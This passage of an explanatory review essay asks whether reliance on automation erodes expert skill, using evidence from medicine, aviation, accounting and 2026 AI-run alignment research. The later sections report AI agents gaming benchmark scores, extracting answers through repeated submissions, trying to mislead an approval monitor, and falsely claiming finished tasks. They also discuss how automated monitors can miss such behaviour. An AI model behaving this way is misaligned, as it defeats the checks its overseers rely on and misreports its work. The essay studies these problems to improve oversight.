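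Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's advice. For a randomly chosen half of them, the advice contained serious, deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice.

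Knowing about AI's weaknesses did not protect the physicians, even though they were free to ignore the advice. It may still have helped a little, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

People defer to advice from other people as well as from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and others in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A supervisor who depends on a junior colleague's reading can go wrong in the same way.

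### How artificial were these tests?

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than in normal use. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the AI erred on 28 of Taib's 60 cases. Higher error rates make the experiments practical, because if an AI made one mistake in a hundred cases, each reader would have to examine 1,400 cases to see 14 mistakes.

High error rates in a study exaggerate how often AI would mislead a doctor in a normal week, but not necessarily how likely she is to accept any particular mistake. She might be more likely to accept one in practice, because a tool that is almost always right gives her little reason to stay alert. The participants also knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

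### Why doctors may still do better with AI

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI assistance at realistic error rates. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others.

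According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, are a better test for automation bias. If radiologists had stopped looking wherever the AI flagged nothing, interval cancers should have become more common. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Automation bias may well have led radiologists to miss some cancers, but not enough to cancel out the benefit.

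The evidence from colonoscopy is less clear. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that this overstates the gain, because endoscopists in such trials often alternate between working with and without AI, which may make them worse without it. Studies of everyday practice have often found no improvement. However, HMP Global Learning Network reports an observational comparison in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer in the 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other improvements in care over the same years could have contributed to this difference.

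AI may also distract endoscopists from serious growths. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that endoscopists in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that the AI's boxes may make endoscopists focus on trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* points out that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so endoscopists would hardly need AI to see them, and that the two patient groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. This reply is reasonable, but it does not rule out distraction.

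Doctors do not always benefit from good AI advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who used GPT-4 therefore gained almost nothing from a tool that did much better than they did. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, but their better answers would still not help physicians who reject them.

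Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking could explain why AI helps in screening but did not help here. An endoscopist can check a box that the AI draws on the screen by looking inside it, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to make one herself. Nobody has tested this idea directly. If it is right, a supervisor would gain more from an AI reviewer that points to a suspicious line of code than from one that labels a paper sound.

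### What carries over to judging research

An endoscopist may examine several patients a day, and a laboratory soon tells her whether a polyp she removed was an adenoma. Her clinic can also track her detection rate and notice if it falls. A research supervisor judges far fewer papers, spends much longer on each, and may never find out whether her judgement was right, so a decline in her ability could go unnoticed for years. But unlike an endoscopist watching live video, she has time to stop and think, so brief lapses of attention should do less damage to her work.

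The studies of skill loss are a poor guide to whether supervisors forget the literature. If three months with AI made the Polish endoscopists worse, it probably changed how hard they looked, since they had not forgotten what an adenoma looks like. The researchers also tested them on the same task they had delegated, whereas a supervisor who delegates her reading still practises judging papers. The worry is that she will judge them with less knowledge, which none of the colonoscopy studies tested.

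Automation bias is more likely to carry over to the supervision of AI research, because it occurred with written cases as well as images, with human advice as well as AI advice, and among people who had the skill to do better. For a supervisor, the equivalent of an unmarked mammogram would be an AI survey that mentions no problem with a method, or an AI reviewer that finds no fault in a paper.

Suppose, for illustration, that a set of AI-written papers contains 100 serious errors, of which a supervisor working alone would catch 30 and an AI reviewer catches 70. If she accepts all of the AI's correct warnings and searches as carefully as before, she should also catch about 9 of the 30 errors it missed, for a total of 79. If her detection rate falls when the AI flags nothing, by as much as it did among Taib's readers, she will catch only about 5 of those 30, for a total of 75. Automation bias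 would then make her miss four more errors, but she would still catch more than twice as many as she would alone.

The example assumes that the errors the AI misses are no harder for her to spot than the others, and that all errors are equally serious. If the agent that wrote the papers and the AI that reviewed them tend to miss the same kinds of errors, the four extra errors could be ones that no other AI check will catch.

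She may not know how many errors the AI misses, either. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out these rates. A researcher who reads AI surveys one at a time has the same difficulty, especially with papers that the surveys leave out.

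Evidence on what professionals forget over many years comes from outside medicine. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated, non-AI software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their situation is closer to that of a researcher who stops reading than anything in the colonoscopy studies is, but the study covers one group of accountants and concerns procedures rather than knowledge of a field. Airline pilots have also worked with automation for decades, and researchers have separately tested how well they handle the controls and how well they think without it.

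## What did cockpit automation do to pilots' skills?

Airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of their flight time, usually during take-off and landing, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes in *Flightpath Management* (2022). The rest of the time, they supervise the automation and have to take over if it fails.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this arrangement might go wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plant operators. She argued that engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators are left with the other tasks, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

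Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching it may have lost them. She will also need more skill than usual, because she will take over when something has already gone wrong.

The knowledge an operator needs to diagnose a fault also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge thought people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

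Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can signal problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging whether a particular decision is acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

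Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge also speculated that operators may learn less about how a plant works if its display lets them take in information without thinking about it. The worry about fluent AI summaries is very similar. Most of the paper is reasoning from general psychology, with few measurements of what operators had forgotten.

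### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested which skills airline pilots had kept. It built on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and others trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up well, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots, however, fly regularly, and airlines expect them to check the computer's work in flight, which might keep their cognitive skills fresh.

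Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, each spent about five hours in a NASA simulator. They flew first with the autopilot on, then by hand while the computer controlled the engines and showed them which way to steer, and finally by hand without either kind of help. A copilot working with the researchers carried out the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

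Only two of the sixteen said they ever practised without these aids, yet most flew well without them. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot, 23% with partial automation and 15% by hand, but these differences were not statistically significant. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they did clearly worst with partial automation, missing the assigned speed in 38% of cases, compared with only 6% by hand.

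Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft along its route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. All but one could still tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misplaced the point where they should abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart but did not descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

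In the last test, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warnings that normally announce a failed instrument, and introduced three faults:

| What the pilots did | Altimeter lagged | Heading was wrong | All airspeed readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
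| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to stalling | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many did not investigate it and kept flying with the faulty instrument. Half of them set off the stall warning four or more times before they resolved the airspeed problem. A supervisor who senses that a result is odd could also fail to investigate it, though often nothing in a flawed paper looks odd.

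### Did attention keep the skills alive?

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the computer handled navigation and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76).

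Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they let their minds drift. This would be encouraging for researchers, because it implies that they could delegate a task without necessarily forgetting how to do it. But the study had only sixteen pilots, so the true correlation for navigation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Less capable pilots might also daydream more and navigate worse for reasons unrelated to automation. Casner and colleagues also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred the decline from the pilots' reports that they had once trained thoroughly in these skills and now seldom practised them.

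### Recent practice and precision

More sensitive measurements show that hand-flying skill also declines without practice. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments, and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who made two or three landings a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, who made 16 or 17. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Ebbatson and others had reported in 2010 that pilots' very recent flying was related to how they handled the controls.

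These results don't really contradict the simulator study, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. A pilot could fly less smoothly than before and still do well. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) used a stricter standard, the one for an airline pilot's licence, and found that the performance of 30 airline pilots fell below it when they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation.

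More recent evidence is less systematic. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a talk by Sunjoo Advani, head of the company International Development of Technology. At one airline, 25% to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after switching off the autopilot during an approach. Without earlier data from the same airline, this does not show a decline. Advani's company also surveyed 23 airlines, and 30% admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly by hand.

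### The crash of Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on approach, so the pilot chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster, but it began to climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. None of the three pilots watching noticed the change. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

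The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for inadequately explaining the automatic systems, and the instructor on board for poorly supervising the pilot. In slides for its board meeting, the NTSB described the pilot as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills", and noted that Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible.

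It is hard to say how much of this was skill loss. The pilot had never flown a visual approach in a real plane without the radio signal that guides the descent, so he may never have fully learned the skill. According to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*, the NTSB found that the pilots' certification and qualifications were not factors in the accident. But being qualified did not guarantee that they could fly this approach or understood the automatic throttle.

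### Safer flights and rustier pilots

Automation has apparently made flying safer, even though it can weaken pilots' skills. The rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen greatly since the 1970s, while cockpits have become far more automated. Better engines, warning systems and training also helped, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), considers automation's contribution substantial because it makes routine procedures more precise and leaves fewer chances for error. Even after the Asiana crash, the NTSB's acting chairman told reporters that automation had made aviation safer, according to the trade publication AIN (2014).

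Regulators have therefore tried to preserve pilots' skills without giving up automation. US rules require airline pilots to train in recovering from a stall by hand and in flying without reliable airspeed readings, a fault that Casner's pilots struggled with. The FAA also encourages airlines, in non-binding guidance, to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. EASA, whose advice is also voluntary, is more cautious and asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots can practise safely with passengers on board.

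Pilots may not practise flying by hand even when a regulator recommends it. EASA reports that some European airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing. Advani's survey found that pilots also avoid flying by hand because they fear that their airline's monitoring software will flag small deviations. In the same survey, less experienced pilots practised least.

Predictable practice may not help much, either. In the simulator study, pilots whose airlines had them practise with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. The FAA similarly warns that well-known exercises may not reveal a pilot's true skill, and recommends adding unexpected ones. It also reports that manual flying errors during unusual events tend to involve weak cognitive skills,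 which fits what Casner and colleagues found.

### Accountants without their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied the accountants whom Lenharo mentions. The accountants worked for a Finnish company that used specialised software to account for its clients' buildings, machines and other long-term assets. The software calculated how much value each asset lost per year, which is complicated in Finland because the figures for the accounts and for the tax office can differ. In 2015, the company replaced the software with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people.

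Months later, the accountants noticed that their balance sheets did not match. For two years, nobody had allocated the differences between the two sets of figures. The old software had done this automatically, and some of the accountants did not know it needed doing. Before the switch, managers had dropped the function from the new system as a "luxury feature", and the accountants had not known enough to object.

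While they had the software, the accountants had also stopped keeping up with their field. They got little out of seminars on changes in tax law because they knew the software's developers would build the changes in. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) quotes one accountant who had checked the software's reports only roughly, "mainly just trusting that they will be correct". A researcher who relies on AI to follow new papers could easily fall into the same habit.

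The case is weaker evidence than short descriptions of it suggest. The 2018 paper describes only three people who had used both systems, and one of them had never learned to do the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. Both studies relied on interviews rather than tests. The later paper also gives the period of use as seven years rather than more than a decade. The loss was expensive but not permanent, since the accountants recovered by studying the rules, working out the old software's logic from its past reports, and paying its maker for advice.

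### How closely does research supervision resemble flying?

Judging research resembles the tasks Casner's pilots did worst, navigating without the computer and working out which instrument is wrong, more than it resembles holding an aircraft steady. Pilots also have advantages over research supervisors. They practise emergencies in simulators, take regular tests, and usually see the result of a mistake within minutes. If pilots' cognitive skills are weak despite these advantages, supervisors who rely heavily on AI have reason to worry about their own.

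Supervisors have more time than pilots, though, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. A supervisor who has forgotten how a dataset was made can look it up before she approves a paper, if she realises she needs to. The accountants also had time to look things up, but that didn't help them with a task they didn't know existed.

Supervisors may also get more practice at handling failures than pilots do. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who deal with alarms all day learn a great deal about their plant. Agents still fail often enough to give supervisors similar experience, at least with failures that are easy to see. As agents improve, supervisors will get less of this practice, and the remaining errors will probably be harder to spot.

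Aviation also has a system for learning from its failures. Investigators spent almost a year establishing what happened on flight 214, then made recommendations to the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. Few flawed research papers receive similar scrutiny, so researchers know much less about which errors supervisors of AI research miss and who eventually finds them.

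## Who or what has caught the errors in AI-run research?

Several teams that let AI agents run research in 2026 have published what went wrong and how they noticed. These accounts are more direct evidence than any from medicine or aviation. But the teams wrote them mostly to show what agents can do, and seldom recorded who found a particular error or what that person had read.

### Why errors in alignment research may stay hidden

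Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, have made a detailed case that AI-run alignment research could mislead its supervisors. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research.

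The argument depends on how easily people can check a task. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers may not help much, since they will tend to make the same mistake.

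Interpreting a measurement is often a task of this kind. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they test substitutes, such as honesty benchmarks and lie-detecting probes, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the system itself.

Combining evidence is just as hard to supervise. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the only possible error is in an assumption they all share, the chance is one in ten. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem using ten papers that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave.

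Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to notice. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that this is a test. Copies of the same model may repeat an error across many papers. Agents also write so much that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

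A well-read supervisor may recognise that ten papers share a disputed assumption, or remember that an honesty benchmark has misled people before. Her reading helps her much less with a mistake that no earlier researcher has made.

In most sciences, later work corrects errors that reviewers miss. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but gave up the idea after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Researchers trying to make AI more capable get feedback far sooner, because they can train a model, test it and adjust. But the real test of an alignment method is how a system behaves once people use it. If the safety evidence was wrong, the system may do great harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

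This part of the argument is convincing for the most dangerous systems, but less so for today's. A flawed method may fail visibly on a weaker model first. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. They predict that errors will become harder to find, but give no figure for how many supervisors miss now.

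### Nine agents on a crisp problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, reported on automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

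Wen and colleagues made this a crisp task by scoring each method on the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scored 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct answers, a method that brought the student to 75% would recover 0.75 of the gap. In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

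Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The nine agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the agents had a different job. They could invent new methods, and they worked for a total of 800 hours. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them choose whatever happened to do well on the test data.

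Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter summary of the project, reports that the agents' best method also worked on new kinds of data, recovering 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's preferences was too simple. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, while another method had recovered 0.97. A supervisor who read only the summary would therefore conclude that the best method had failed at production scale, but the technical report describes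 no production-scale test of that method.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- **Ignoring the teacher.** On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it.
- **Running the code.** The student was supposed to judge whether pieces of code were correct. Agents ran the code against tests and read off the answers.
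- **Extracting the answers.** An agent could change one prediction, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of.
- **Picking lucky runs.** An agent trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance, kept the best, and used it to train the next generation.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They tried to block the tricks, but the agents found others. Anthropic says people detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score.

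Someone had to look at how a method worked and recognise that it had bypassed the teacher. Automated scoring alone could not have caught the tricks, because they produced high scores. Testing the methods on less familiar problems did not reliably expose the tricks either. Wen and colleagues found that some methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on harder problems they had set aside.

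That takes an understanding of the experiment's purpose, but probably not much knowledge of the literature. A newcomer who knew that the student was supposed to learn from the teacher could see that running the code defeats the purpose. Wen and colleagues knew the field well but did not foresee the tricks, though they recognised them afterwards. They report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than proposing those methods would have. That is encouraging for supervision, though they expect some future methods to be hard to verify.

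### When agents also review the literature

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner delegated the literature review as well, in a larger project called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

For each behaviour, four "librarian" agents first searched the web, read papers and wrote a shared survey. One covered general training methods, another methods specific to the behaviour, and a third recent related work. The fourth covered why the behaviour arises and how researchers measure it, including the known pitfalls of the usual measures. Each survey entry explained how a method works, when it would or would not help, and how to reproduce it. These explanations are much more useful to a supervisor than a list of accuracy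 scores.

Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then read the survey and proposed methods. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and citing at least five references. It then trained the model for about half an hour and received a score for how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method had closed. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours.

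To find out which parts of this system mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment with some of them removed:

| What the agents could use | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|
| Literature review, internet and each other's results | 23.3% |
| Literature review and each other's results | 29.4% |
| Each other's results only | 20.7% |
| Literature review and internet | 17.1% |

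Without internet access, agents scored 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without it. This gap is weak evidence that the delegated review helped, because each score comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same setup changed the score by more than the differences in the table. Agents with the survey also scored six points lower when they had internet access, which is hard to explain except as chance.

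Even a reliable gain would only show that the survey helped the agents. Chen and colleagues did not compare the survey with one written by people or test what any human supervisor learned from it.

### Following the dominant literature

The agents tended to settle on the method that already dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

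This may not have been a mistake, since methods may be popular because they work. Agents sometimes switched when a different method scored better, and scores kept rising even as the variety of ideas declined slightly. But when Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another AI judged to be surprising, the agents found a power-seeking method that did much better in a separate behavioural test. For sycophancy, the same rule led to a method that did worse in that test. A narrow search may therefore miss good methods, but we can't tell how often. We also can't tell how much of the narrowing the librarians' survey caused, because the research agents had probably learned about the dominant methods during training.

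Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, found a similar reliance on existing work. For each of 152 papers from a major machine-learning conference, they gave an agent a general research direction and the earlier papers that the work had built on. They scored how closely the agent's choices matched those of the human researchers on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's best idea for each paper scored 0.29 on average. Its experiment plans scored 0.36 when it was given the human idea, and the papers it wrote from finished results scored 0.65.

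According to an AI classifier, 78% of the agent's ideas mainly combined elements of the papers it had received. Si and colleagues checked 20 cases by hand and found this pattern in 17 of the agent's ideas and in none of the human ones. The agent's experiment plans also tended to rely on common models and standard measures.

These scores don't measure errors, because a plan that differs from the human one can still be good. Si and colleagues also used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it could not have seen the target papers during training. But conventional plans are a concern for supervision, because an agent that writes them could easily leave out an unusual control, such as the one missing from the invented probe paper. A person would then have to know to ask for it.

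### Did experienced researchers do better?

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

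The people were at a serious disadvantage because they submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero while passing the checks on the model's general abilities. A method scores zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve, even if it improves all the others. A researcher who saw a zero would change something and try again, as the agents did about 150 times. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the people they recruited.

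In a second test, 30 runs started from one of the human ideas, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues then gave five agents on the same team five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The methods were more varied at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts and the final scores were no better.

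Wen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in the April project. They gave each of nine agents a different starting direction, and this team improved faster and finished higher than a team without assigned directions. They compared only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. The directions were also deliberately vague, whereas the August agents received complete proposals. During development, Wen and colleagues had noticed that committing agents to specific ideas in advance led to worse results, although in that case Claude had written the ideas.

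The August result does not show that researchers' knowledge no longer matters. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents without a human idea still read published literature written by people. The experiment also tested whether knowledge helps in choosing a method when a benchmark will measure how well it works, but a supervisor needs her knowledge most where there is no such benchmark.

One of the human proposals shows how reading can warn a researcher about a method's risks. Its author wanted to make a model more honest and decided against preference optimisation because an earlier paper had found that it could backfire with few training examples. In that paper, a model's refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%. A summary of successful methods might omit such a failure. Even so, the agents' best method for the same behaviour scored higher than the human proposal, and it did not use preference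 optimisation either.

### What the automated checks caught

Chen and colleagues relied on automated checks much more than the April team had. One AI monitor read each method's code before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a more capable model. A second compared the code with the agent's description of it. After each run, a third checked the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating.

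This last monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, some for more than one reason. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none was among the methods the team reported.

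These numbers are reassuring about the cheating the monitor detected, but they don't measure how much it missed. The research agents and several of the monitors also ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Additional benchmarks caught a different kind of error. One team of agents tried to improve a model's score on a single benchmark for resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents, and its method closed 71% of the gap. That would have looked like a great success without the results from two other benchmarks, where the same method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, meaning it made the model worse on the second.

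Another check prevented the agents from making models look safe by having them refuse too much. In a week-long run on a larger model, 340 submissions received a score and 73 failed at least one check. Of these, 69 failed because the model had started to refuse harmless requests. One of those 69 had the highest score of any submission, more than twice that of the best one that passed.

The machine applied this check, but Chen and colleagues added it before the run because they knew that the easiest way for a model to look safer is to refuse more requests. Before accepting each benchmark, they also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. In this project, people applied much of their knowledge of the field before the agents started, when they decided what to measure and which shortcuts to block. A supervisor who had not learned about over-refusal might have left the check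 out, and the agents' scores would not have revealed the omission.

One problem did get past the checks. Chen and colleagues required each method to preserve the model's general abilities, but their tests used so few questions that a model could lose roughly 11 points without failing. On a test of following instructions, scores fell with the reported methods for all ten behaviours, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if the methods had no effect, the probability of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because the runs shared test questions and some of the models. Chen and colleagues describe general capability as largely preserved in their opening summary and report the falls in an appendix. A careful reader who knows basic statistics could see the problem, but only by reading the appendix.

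Neither project describes an error in a finished result that passed every other check and was caught only because someone recognised it from an earlier paper. This is weak evidence against the worry about delegated reading, because both teams chose problems with clear scores, where knowledge of earlier papers matters least. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise research that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

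### A computer-checked proof that still needed experts

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to supervise AI, because a computer can check a proof line by line. In November 2026, five physicists and mathematicians examined a proof by OpenAI's AI system that was meant to show that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof had a written version and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written version ran to 1,147 pages.

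The computer determined whether the steps of the proof were valid. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harder question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. In a statement on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues described checking that the definitions in the Lean version matched those that physicists and mathematicians use, and that the two versions of the proof agreed.

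They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, a valid proof that a shape has four equal sides doesn't establish that it is a square, because it might be a diamond. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof builds. This omission does not make the theorem false, and a proof checker does not test for it. To notice it, the experts had to know what earlier researchers had done. That is a different kind of knowledge from knowing what makes a theory a Yang–Mills theory, which they needed to see that the theorem was too weak.

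This is the clearest case here of experts finding a fault that automated checking could not. Few AI-written papers will receive such a review, because the five experts had spent decades in the field and one of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the problem. We can't tell how much of their knowledge came from reading, since people who helped build a field remember much of its history directly.

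### When the authors are the checkers

On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades, although they already had an equally fast one that used randomness.

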